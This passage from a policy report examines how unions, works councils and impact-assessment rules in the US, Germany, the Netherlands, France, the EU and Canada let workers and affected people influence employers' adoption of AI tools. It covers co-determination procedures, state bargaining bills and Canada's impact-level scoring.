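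The duty of human oversight probably mattered more than the duty to bargain. Politico could have fixed its failure to give notice by giving notice, negotiating and then launching the same tools. The lack of oversight was harder to fix, because it is hard for editors to check reports that a product writes on demand for thousands of subscribers. So a union that wants to be able to stop a system may do better to negotiate a standard the system must meet than a promise to discuss it. The notice clause was also tied to the introduction of a tool, so Politico could have signed with a supplier long before giving notice.

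### Employers that refuse

Unions can win these clauses only if employers will discuss them, and many won't. In British Columbia, unions told the provincial labour federation that employers in several industries had refused to bargain over AI language. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes how the faculty union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology asked for AI to be covered by the contract's existing terms on technological change, for a joint committee, and for disclosure of AI surveillance together with human review of AI decisions on hiring and discipline. The institute answered that the technology was changing too quickly for contract language to keep up. The union was unconvinced, but AI was not a priority in that round, and it settled without any of its three demands. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their employer would not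 discuss it.

The argument about speed has some merit, since a clause that names particular tools will date quickly. But a duty to consult does not depend on what the technology can do. The film technicians' union in the same province has a contract that requires consultation before an employer deploys an AI tool. Much of the contract's language goes back to 2023, and one of the union's officials says it still holds up, though it needs revising.

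Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so when talks fail an arbitration board writes the contract. In August 2026 such a board set terms for 14,000 health workers at 57 hospitals and rejected their union's request for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board thought the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. If so, the union can test that article in a grievance, and it lost less than the rejection suggests. The contract expires in March 2027, so the union can ask for notice again soon.

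### Laws that would move bargaining ahead of the purchase

Where employers refuse, unions have turned to legislatures. Federal law largely bars American states from writing their own bargaining rules for private companies (a restriction known as preemption), so three recent state bills on notice and bargaining cover only public employers.

| Bill | When it would apply | Bargaining over the purchase | Outcome |
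|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 1622 | Before an employer adopts or modifies AI that affects pay, hours or conditions | Yes | Died in the House in February 2026 |
| New York S10025 | Twelve months before procurement begins | Yes | Introduced in April 2026 and sent to a Senate committee |
| California AB 2656 | 45 days before an employer develops, buys or requires generative AI for work within union members' jobs | No, notice only | Vetoed in September 2026 |

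Washington's bill would have lifted the ban on state agencies bargaining over AI and made its adoption a mandatory subject of negotiation. It passed the House in 2025, stalled in a Senate committee, and returned to the House in 2026, where it missed a February deadline. Supporters told legislators that it would cost nothing extra because it only moved bargaining ahead of implementation. But it would also have let unions negotiate over whether to use AI, whereas cities now have to negotiate only over its impacts.

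The Association of Washington Cities' *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026) sets out opponents' case that elected leaders should choose the tools that serve their residents, and that bargaining over every product with AI in it would be slow and expensive. The concern about cost has some merit, because a late amendment defined AI as almost any machine-based system that produces predictions or recommendations. That would include much ordinary office software, although the duty to bargain applied only where the system affected pay, hours or working conditions. The argument about elected leaders is weaker, because a duty to bargain does not require cities to agree. Police and firefighters are an exception, because their contract disputes in Washington go to binding arbitration, so an arbitrator might have made the final decision. The association said cities were open to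 giving employees notice and consulting them, as long as this happened outside collective bargaining.

The same amendment exempted suppliers' updates to AI already in use, even if they affected pay or performance reviews. If a city had bought a harmless scheduling tool and the supplier had later added a feature that scored employees, the city would not have had to bargain over the new feature. Suppliers increasingly deliver AI through updates, so the exemption would have mattered more each year.

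New York's bill would involve unions earliest in the buying process. The State Senate's *An act to amend the civil service law* (2026) would require a public employer to notify the union a year before issuing a request for information, which asks suppliers what is available. The notice would include an analysis of which workers the system might displace, the skills they would lack and the budget for retraining. The employer and the union would then bargain over both acquiring and using the system.

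Of the three proposals, only this one would apply at the point when an objection is easiest to accept. But a buyer would have to analyse the effects of a system it had not yet chosen, a year before asking suppliers what exists, so the analysis might be little more than guesswork. A year's notice followed by an 18-month tender, the length planned for the NHS platform, would also put two and a half years between the first notice and a contract. The bill sets no penalty for skipping the notice and no procedure for resolving a deadlock. New York's public employees are not allowed to strike, so their unions would rely mainly on delay and publicity.

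California's AB 2656 would have required much less. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 2, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2656* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Counties had complained that it would apply to benign tools such as notetakers in video meetings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656* (2026). The final text partly met this objection. An early version covered any use of generative AI on union members' work, while the last one covered only developing it, buying it or requiring employees to use it.

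The counties also argued that the bill was unnecessary because state law already required them to negotiate over significant changes to working conditions. Two lawyers who advise public employers made the same point in Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (2026), though they conceded that there may be no precedent applying this duty to AI. Unions could cite the lawyers' view that agencies must bargain over technological changes that affect core terms of employment, and demand such bargaining without any new law.

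Unions did far better in California with other kinds of rules. In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted automated decisions about workers, objecting that its notice requirements covered even innocuous tools. In 2026 he signed seven of the nine AI bills that labour leaders had pushed for and vetoed the other two, which concerned healthcare work (Johnson, 2026). One of the new laws, SB 947, is the successor to SB 7 and bars employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss people without human oversight and corroborating evidence. Others ban AI that infers workers' emotions, ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and require that licensed professionals make clinical decisions (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

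Unlike the contract clauses in the previous examples, these laws protect workers who have no union. However, as the federation describes them, they limit how an employer may use a system but not whether it may buy one. Newsom has twice rejected bills built around advance notice and has been more willing to sign bans on specific uses. Liz Shuler, who leads the national union federation AFL-CIO, welcomed the package but said there was still a long way to go before workers had a say in how employers develop and introduce AI.

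### People outside the bargain

Only about 10 percent of American employees belonged to a union at the start of 2026, according to the official figure that AI Job Watch quotes. Membership was roughly a third in the public sector and about 6 percent in private companies. Nine in ten employees therefore have to rely on legislation or their employer's goodwill. Even where a union exists, enforcement can stall. In early 2025, the National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when President Trump dismissed one of its members, and it could not decide cases for months.

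One proposed remedy is sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate minimum terms for every firm in an industry, including those without a union. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough to protect workers during a technological change, and that sectoral bargaining can help. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) backs the PRO Act, a long-stalled federal bill that would raise penalties for employers who break labour law and make first contracts easier to win. The bill's main provisions would not change the line the Supreme Court drew between decisions and effects.

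Evidence from the United States gives some support to sectoral bargaining. The studios negotiate with writers and actors through a single association, and East Coast port employers negotiate with dockworkers through another. Some of the strongest terms on AI and automation came from these talks, perhaps because a studio that accepts a limit knows that its main rivals have accepted it too. But both groups of workers could also shut down their industries, which may explain the strong terms better than the form of the talks does. Industry-wide terms are also poorly suited to challenging a particular purchase. They can set minimum severance or ban a practice, but a hospital's staff would still need some local right to object to triage software their hospital was about to buy.

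Broader bargaining rights would still cover only workers. An association of police unions sponsored AB 2656, and a police federation testified for Washington's HB 1622. Officers have good reason to want notice of software that writes their reports or rates their performance. The people police cameras record have a different interest, and a police union that won the right to bargain over facial recognition would have no duty to represent them.

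## What happens where the law requires employee representatives to agree?

A German employer that wants to introduce software able to monitor its staff usually needs the agreement of the works council at that workplace. Employees elect this council whether or not they belong to a union, and its powers come from statute rather than contract talks. If the council refuses, the employer may not go ahead, but either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board, whose decision binds both.

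### Software that can monitor staff

The most important rule for AI is section 87(1) no. 6 of the German *Works Constitution Act*, which gives the works council co-determination whenever an employer introduces or uses technical devices "designed to monitor" how employees behave or perform. The courts read this much more broadly than its literal wording, which would cover a time clock but not a chatbot. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, a device need only be objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends to do with it.

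Most workplace software records who did what and when, so most AI tools meet this test. Südwesttextil, an employers' association for the textile industry, reluctantly accepts this in its position paper *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), which concludes that introducing and using AI systems regularly requires the council's consent. A device can meet the test without storing anything. In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, held that an employer needed an agreement for headsets that let managers listen to employees talking to each other, even if nobody recorded the conversations.

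Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023) asked parliament to narrow the right so that it applies only where an employer actually uses data to monitor people. This would spare employers from negotiating over harmless tools, which is a real drawback of the present test. But a council can see what a system records much more easily than what managers do with the records, so under Bitkom's version it would often learn of the monitoring only after it had begun.

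The clause covers many systems but only one aspect of each. A council can insist on limits to monitoring, but section 87 doesn't let it decide whether an AI system should replace people. Councils also like to settle how long the employer keeps personal data and where it stores them, but in December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse held that they cannot force an employer to agree to data protection terms under this clause. If a purchase leads to a major restructuring, the council can force the employer to accept a "social plan", which compensates the employees who lose out, but it can't force agreement on whether the restructuring happens. In American terms, German councils have something close to decision bargaining over monitoring and effects bargaining over jobs.

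The council must also approve guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including those an employer draws up with the help of AI. It has a say over general principles for assessing staff and over protecting their health. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview, a general AI office assistant wouldn't normally trigger the rule on selection guidelines, but a tool that picks candidates for redundancy would.

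### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

The best-known German ruling on generative AI went against the employees' representatives. The employer, which Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe as a global medical technology manufacturer, let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts they paid for themselves. It also published guidelines on the intranet. The group works council, which represents employees across a group of companies, asked the employer to block ChatGPT and, when it refused, applied for an interim injunction.

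In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected the application, for reasons Schulke and Papke set out in *Germany*. Section 87 covers employees' conduct in the workplace but not how they do their work, which is what the guidelines dealt with. The employer could not look into employees' private accounts, so it could not use ChatGPT to monitor them. Browser histories might show who had used it, but the employer and the council already had an agreement on browsers. The council had also not shown a concrete danger to health.

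This was one lower court's decision in urgent proceedings on unusual facts, and Schulke and Papke expect a different outcome when an employer provides company accounts. An employer that buys business licences can usually see some usage data, so the monitoring clause becomes relevant again. A firm can therefore avoid the council only if it neither provides accounts nor sees how employees use the tool. Few companies would want to run important work that way, since they would also give up control over what employees type into it.

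The court pointed out that the employer still had to inform and consult the council about its plans, because section 90 of the Act expressly mentions AI. But the court held that a breach of section 90 would not justify an injunction. Under that reasoning, a German council can stop a launch only where it has a right of co-determination.

### How the conciliation board decides

The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members to the board and choose an independent chair together. If they can't agree on the chair or the number of members, the labour court decides. An employer can't easily avoid the board by arguing that the council has no right of co-determination. Buse (2025), a law firm writing about restructurings, explains that the court will set up the board unless the board obviously lacks jurisdiction.

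The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they resume the discussion and vote again, this time with the chair. If each side has two members and nobody switches, the chair's vote decides the case by three to two. The board must consider both the needs of the business and the interests of the employees. Its award takes the place of an agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the board's powers.

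Neither the council nor the employer can block the process by staying away, because the chair and the members present then decide without the absentees. The employer pays the costs, including fees for the chair and for members from outside the workplace. In return, the council cannot call a strike, because the Act forbids industrial action between it and the employer, though unions keep their right to strike for a collective agreement.

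Co-determination therefore gives the council less than a full veto. The council can stop the employer from acting alone, but it can't stop the board from approving the system. The Act doesn't require the board to approve it, either. Because the board's members have to weigh both sides' interests, they will most likely approve the system with conditions, and both sides negotiate knowing this.

### One purchase under these rules

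Suppose a call centre with 600 employees at a single site wants to buy a tool that transcribes calls, suggests replies and gives each agent a quality score. The company is invented, but the steps follow the Act.

While managers are still planning, they must tell the council what the tool does, hand over the necessary documents, and discuss its effects on the work. They must do this early enough for objections to influence the plan. Gehrmann and colleagues add that the employer doesn't have to create documents that don't yet exist, and there may be little documentation of how a supplier's proprietary model produces a score.

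The council's right to call in an expert helps here. The Act normally limits this right to cases where the council's work requires an expert, but since 2021 it has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI. The employer therefore can't refuse on the grounds that the council already knows enough or that the IT department can explain everything. The two sides still have to agree on who the expert is, how much work the expert does and what it costs. If they can't, the council can ask the labour court to give approval in the employer's place. Like the council, the expert must keep the employer's secrets.

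The managers could sign the supplier's contract during these talks, because section 87 covers introducing and using a device, not buying one. But they would then be paying for software they could not yet lawfully switch on. In an ordinary purchase, money already spent makes an objection harder to win. Here some of that pressure shifts to the employer, which pays licence fees for every month of disagreement. A careful employer therefore negotiates first or makes the contract conditional on the council's agreement.

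In the talks, the council would probably accept transcription and focus on the scores. It might ask that managers see only team averages, and that no one lose a bonus or face a warning because of a score. If the managers insist on individual scores, either side can call the board, which might allow the scores to be used for training but not for discipline.

If the managers launch the tool without waiting for the council's agreement, the council can ask a court for an injunction. Covington notes that courts may stop a rollout or suspend a system already in operation, and that employees may not have to follow instructions based on it. If the call centre had installed the tool before it had a council, a new council could still demand an agreement on it. However, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *1 ABR 31/19* (2021) that a council can have the unlawful situation ended but cannot have its consequences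 undone. If the tool had already scored agents for two months, a court could order the employer to switch it off, but the council might have no claim to reverse what managers had done in the meantime.

An agreement binds the employer directly and gives employees rights they can't sign away without the council's consent. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but the terms on monitoring stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. The council's right covers a system's use as well as its introduction, so an update that added emotion detection to the scores would probably need agreement too. Washington State's failed bill on AI bargaining would have exempted such an update.

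The position changes if the company runs several call centres on one central system. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 20/21* (2022), which concerned the company-wide use of Microsoft Office 365, the court gave the right to the central works council, which represents all of a company's sites. SHRM's *Germany* reports that the local council that sought a ban on the headsets was likewise not the body responsible, because the company had introduced the system everywhere and a central IT department managed it. The local council had first gone to court by 2021 but did not learn this until 2024. Cloud software is nearly always central, so the employees most opposed to it at one site may have to persuade colleagues elsewhere before they can formally object.

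### Trading the right for speed

Most disputes never reach a board. Employers want to introduce new systems quickly, and councils want influence over matters the monitoring clause doesn't cover, such as training or jobs. The two sides often settle on a framework agreement covering all AI. Neither can force one on the other, so the employer has to offer something in return.

*Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (vbw, 2026), a model agreement from the Bavarian business association, shows what the employer wants in exchange. It lets the employer introduce an AI system provisionally while negotiations with the council continue. A council that signs it keeps its right to negotiate but loses most of its power to delay, which is its main source of leverage. That may be a fair trade for a guarantee against layoffs, but it is a poor one for a promise of regular meetings.

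Councils also have to decide which systems to contest. The law firm CMS says in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that the label "artificial intelligence" often provokes resistance to useful functions, such as the automatic meeting notes in Microsoft's Copilot. CMS advises employers, but its point is fair, because a council that spends its limited time on meeting notes has less time to examine software that ranks people for dismissal.

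### Consent in the Netherlands, consultation in France

Dutch works councils have a similar right, but the procedure differs. Companies with at least 50 employees must have a council, and under article 27 of the Dutch Works Councils Act the employer needs its consent for systems that are suitable for monitoring employees' attendance, behaviour or performance. If the council refuses, the employer has to ask a district court for permission. The court may grant it only if the refusal was unreasonable or if weighty business reasons require the decision. If the employer goes ahead without the council's consent or the court's permission, the council has a month to declare the decision void.

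A German board can write its own compromise, while a Dutch court mostly rules on the employer's proposal as it stands. A Dutch council that rejects a moderate proposal therefore risks getting nothing, as does an employer that makes an extreme one.

French law requires the employer only to consult the elected staff committee (the *comité social et économique*) before introducing new technology, and the employer may ignore the committee's opinion. Even so, in February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools until the consultation was complete. The company had argued that it was only running a pilot, but the court found that employees were already using the tools, so the company had begun to introduce them.

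The Hamburg and Nanterre employers both had to consult their staff representatives on AI, but the Hamburg court thought that a breach could not justify an injunction, while the Nanterre court ordered a suspension. A duty to consult can therefore delay a launch if a court will require the consultation to come first. The delay is short, since a French committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and after that the employer is free to proceed. Within that time the committee can find out what the system does and make its objections public, but it can't make the employer change anything.

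European Union law requires less. Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at work. An employer that doesn't can be fined. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, allocating tasks and monitoring performance. The Act lets member states protect workers better, so the German and Dutch rules still apply.

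| Rule | Before introducing the system, the employer must | If the representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, monitoring clause | Reach agreement with the works council | A conciliation board decides |
| Netherlands, article 27 | Obtain the works council's consent | The employer needs a court's permission |
| France, new technology | Consult the staff committee | The employer can go ahead once consultation ends |
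| EU AI Act, article 26(7) | Inform representatives and workers, if the system is high-risk | The employer can go ahead |

In most EU countries, a worker whose employer buys a high-risk AI system has a right to be told about it, and any further rights depend on national law.

### Agreements that unions won

Scandinavian unions did much to develop the idea that workers should agree to new technology before it arrives. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how computers would change its members' jobs. Local technology agreements followed, and in 1975 the national union and employer federations signed a general agreement. It required employers to explain planned computer systems in language that ordinary workers could understand, and it let workers elect their own representatives on data systems. These representatives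 resemble the German council's expert, but they came from the shop floor.

In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s, Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers designed their own page make-up tools for newspapers to give typographers an alternative to the systems on the market. Designing the tools did not oblige publishers to buy them, but the unions had some leverage because newspapers could not easily be published without their members.

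The union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea has the same kind of power. In January 2026 it declared that no humanoid robot would enter its plants without an agreement between labour and management. Hyundai had just announced plans to use its Atlas robot, starting at its factory in the US state of Georgia. The warning is credible because the union represents tens of thousands of workers and has often gone on strike, but the union has no power over the Georgia plant. An employer can install a machine in another country even if a union or council keeps it out of its own workplace.

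### Does co-determination slow technology down?

The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* reports that in September 2026 the German employers' federation BDA said that co-determination was often sluggish and that it held back new work equipment. The argument is plausible, since a right to withhold agreement is useful only if withholding it causes delay. But the law might also speed up adoption if employees are more willing to accept a system whose limits their own representatives negotiated, which is roughly what managers at Kaiser Permanente found with their unions.

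Research on the question gives employers little support. The economists Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that in German workplaces the effect of a council depended on the kind of work. Where many jobs were physically demanding, workplaces with a council had more digital equipment, perhaps because councils welcomed machines that reduced physical strain.

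Comparisons like these are limited because works councils are mostly found in large companies, which buy more technology anyway. Researchers can adjust for size, but not for everything else that distinguishes a firm with a council. The same caution applies to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher*, in which the foundation, which is close to the unions, says that companies with co-determination do better at digitalisation.

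The cleanest evidence concerns company boards. Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The government then abolished this duty for new corporations but kept it for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before the change with firms founded shortly after it, which should otherwise be alike because the law set the cutoff. They found no effect on wages, but firms with employees on the board had more capital, in total and relative to their labour. Employees with a third of the seats can't block anything, whereas a works council can, so the result is better evidence about worker representation in general than about the monitoring clause.

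None of these three studies measures what employers complain about, which is how long a council takes to approve an AI tool and how many tools employers drop because they expect a fight. Figures on how long conciliation boards take and what they decide about AI would do more to settle the argument than another comparison of firms with and without a council.

### Plans to change the law

The BDA wants employers to be able to decide provisionally in especially urgent cases, without the council's consent or a board's ruling. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argues that jobs depend on this when firms lose orders and digital projects drag on. For AI, much would depend on who decides what counts as urgent. Almost any employer can say that its competitors are already using a tool, and a provisional system that staff have used for a year is hard to remove.

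The BDA also wants deadlines for the talks. In restructurings such as plant closures or layoffs, an employer could decide alone if the deadline passed without an agreement, and the council could only check the decision afterwards. If the dispute then went to a conciliation board instead, employers would still get faster decisions and councils would keep access to a neutral chair. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall* reports that Germany's metalworkers' union rejects the employers' plans and wants councils to have more power.

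The governing coalition has said it wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and it looked to employers and unions for proposals. By December 2026 the two sides had agreed a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The government may now have to choose between their positions.

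### People without a council

Co-determination has no effect where there is no council. A study by the employer-linked institute IW found that only 7 percent of German workplaces have one. Because these are mostly large, they cover about one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but in most small firms they don't. This is one reason to want rules that apply to everyone. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute at the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI but that standards above company level are indispensable.

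Public employees elect staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the federal law has none of the AI clauses in the Works Constitution Act. A staff council at a federal agency may therefore have to prove that it needs an expert, where a works council wouldn't. The constitution also limits staff councils' power. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court held that officials who answer to parliament must ultimately make decisions of real importance to the public. This limit is legally binding in Germany and resembles the objection that American cities raised against bargaining over AI.

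Customers and welfare applicants have no part in these negotiations. In the invented call centre, the council can negotiate over the agents' scores, but not over whether the tool also records the callers' moods. If Amsterdam had been a German city, the staff council could have bargained over what Smart Check recorded about caseworkers, but welfare applicants would still have had to rely on an advisory body. Job applicants are a partial exception. The council's say over selection guidelines covers hiring, so a council that objects to a biased screening tool protects people who don't yet work there.

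A council that noticed a danger to customers might not be free to warn them, because its members must keep any trade or business secret that the employer has expressly declared confidential. That could well include a supplier's model.

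## Do algorithmic impact assessments give affected people any power?

An algorithmic impact assessment should take account of the patients, claimants and customers an AI system affects, as well as the workers for whom unions and works councils bargain. But under the rules in Canada, the European Union and the US federal government, the organisation that wants the system carries out the assessment and then decides whether to go ahead. Objectors can get useful information from the process, but they can't use it to block the system.

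Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project, such as a dam, and to consider alternatives before approving it. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson* (1989) that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency may still choose the most damaging option. Opponents nevertheless used the Act to delay many projects, because a court could hold up an approval until the agency fixed an inadequate study. This became harder in 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies. Rules on AI also require a study but rarely give opponents a clear right to challenge an inadequate one in court.

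### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada has the oldest of the three regimes. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, requires federal departments to complete an assessment before they use an automated system to make or support a decision that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule covers about 97 institutions, though not the tax agency, and applies to systems they buy as well as those they build. National security systems are exempt.

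A pilot calls for an assessment if its results contribute to decisions about real people. An upgrade that adds analytical functions, or a decision to use the system on a new group of people, also calls for a new assessment.

Officials answer an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring, which starts with 65 questions about risk:

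| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions, so a system can score highly because it combines several databases, even if its decisions do little harm. More worryingly, the secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that knows little about a supplier's model may therefore score lower than one that has investigated it.

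The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, attached these main requirements to each level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
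| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision about a person | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Special approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Level IV comes closest to a binding check, because the department can't approve the system on its own. But ministers hold the power, and the people affected have no part in the approval at any level.

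Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department gets at least 80 percent of those points (62), its impact score is cut by 15 percent. For example, a system that scores 95, or 56 percent of the maximum, would be at Level III. The cut would lower its score to about 81, or 48 percent, which is Level II. The department would then no longer need the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision.

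Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points. A department can earn the discount with the other 67, without consulting anyone. Consultation could also give a department the points it still needs for the discount, even if everyone it consulted opposed the system, because the questions cover whether it consulted people and how it handled their concerns, not whether they agreed.

### Scoring an employment insurance model

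One assessment covered a machine learning model that Canada's employment department used once, on a backlog of old employment insurance claims whose benefit rates might need recalculating. The model predicted whether each claimant's rate would go up, go down or stay the same. Officials could then close the claims with no expected change and concentrate on the others.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* used an older version of the tool, with fewer questions. The points came from these answers:

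| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system replaces a decision that a human would otherwise make | 3 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| There is little or no impact on rights, health, economic interests or the environment | 4 |
| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
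| The data come from several sources | 4 |
| The data have a low security classification, and the government collected and controls them | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

In that version of the tool, 27 points put the model in Level II. The department therefore had to get at least one expert review or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, and it had to post a plain-language notice. The department could use the model to make decisions without human involvement.

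More than half of the 27 points came from the data questions. The questions about harm contributed little because the department chose the mildest answer to each. It estimated that only about 10 percent of the claims would have a different rate, and that the model was 90 percent accurate at recognising the rest. If the model wrongly closed a claim, the claimant would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. The department considered this little or no economic impact, partly because the claims were old and no longer active. It also answered that the people in this line of business were not particularly vulnerable.

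The department hadn't asked any former claimants, who might have disagreed with both answers. It had consulted its lawyers, privacy office and other internal staff, but it answered "no" to the question about external stakeholders. It also hadn't analysed the data for differences by gender. These answers earned no mitigation points, but they didn't affect the level because the department's mitigation score was too far below the 80 percent needed for a discount. Rating the economic harm as more severe probably wouldn't have changed the level either, because Level II covers a quarter of the scale.

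The department described the project in the past tense, so the model had probably already sorted the claims by the time an analyst in the benefits branch completed the form. Publishing the answers could help a critic of the next project, but it came too late to influence this one.

A second employment insurance project scored 30 but was rated Level I, which required no expert review and no notice, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. This is probably because the level depends on the percentage of the maximum score, and the maximum has grown as the secretariat has added questions. The older project's 27 would be only 16 percent of today's 169, although the longer questionnaire would probably also have raised its score.

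### What the 2025 revision changed

The Treasury Board amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Departments had until June 24, 2026 to make older systems comply (Etemad 2026, *SCITUS*).

The change that matters most for affected people is in the questionnaire. The version used for the insurance claims had one question about internal stakeholders and one about external stakeholders, who could all be companies and academics. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the department must say whether it will consult the people "most impacted" by the system and, separately, the people the system will harm. It must also describe any significant concerns that people raised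 and what it did about them. Consultation also has more weight than in an earlier version of the secretariat's scoring page, where it was worth 2 of 46 mitigation points.

Consulting affected people remains optional, and a department that doesn't do so only has to explain why. The department must, however, consult its own lawyers at the concept stage, before it develops or buys the system. This order makes sense for the department, but it means the lawyers can influence the purchase while the people affected may first learn of the system from a notice.

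Officials filling in the questionnaire must state whether they considered other processes and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. For the second question, they can choose answers such as higher costs, slower service or missed targets. If not deploying it would have little effect, as is sometimes the case, they have to write that under "other".

Expert review could include affected people, but it usually won't. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends including people from affected groups "where possible". Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must be able to get a security clearance. Researchers from unions and advocacy groups can qualify, but the department chooses the reviewers and can reject their recommendations. The guide suggests holding the review just before launch,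 when reviewers can examine the actual system, but by then the department has usually paid for the system.

The proposed revision in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have required departments to record complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. This would help people after launch, when a series of complaints might persuade a department to change a system where one early objection could not.

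The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that breaks the directive, but the directive gives affected people no comparable power. They can challenge a decision about their own case, and departments must tell them how, but a successful challenge need not stop the system from deciding other cases.

### The European Union's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar exercise, the fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use a high-risk AI system. It also applies to firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk for life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary company that buys software to rank job applicants, even though that software is high-risk.

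The organisation must carry out the assessment before it first uses the system. It has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what harm those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

After the assessment, the organisation sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on the market, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to wait for the authority's approval. It also doesn't require an assessment before the purchase, so a city could sign a five-year contract and do the assessment afterwards.

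It also doesn't oblige anyone to talk to the affected groups. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues searched the Act's recitals, the non-binding explanations that precede its articles, for 15 terms related to participation, and compared what the recitals suggest with what the articles require. Only Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly suggests involving stakeholders. One recital says that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups in the assessment, but Article 27 doesn't mention involving them.

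The EU's older data protection law goes slightly further. An organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". An AI system that needs an Article 27 assessment will often need a data protection assessment too, so affected groups may do better to cite the older law. But the organisation initially decides whether consultation is appropriate, and it may ignore the views it receives.

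Article 27 would have added little in the case of Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare algorithm. The city would probably have had to list welfare applicants as an affected group, describe the risk of discrimination, and send a form to the regulator. It could have done this without mentioning that the benefit recipients' council had advised it to stop. The regulator would then have learned about the risk only from the city, which is a version of the problem with official records that Pandey and Saxena describe.

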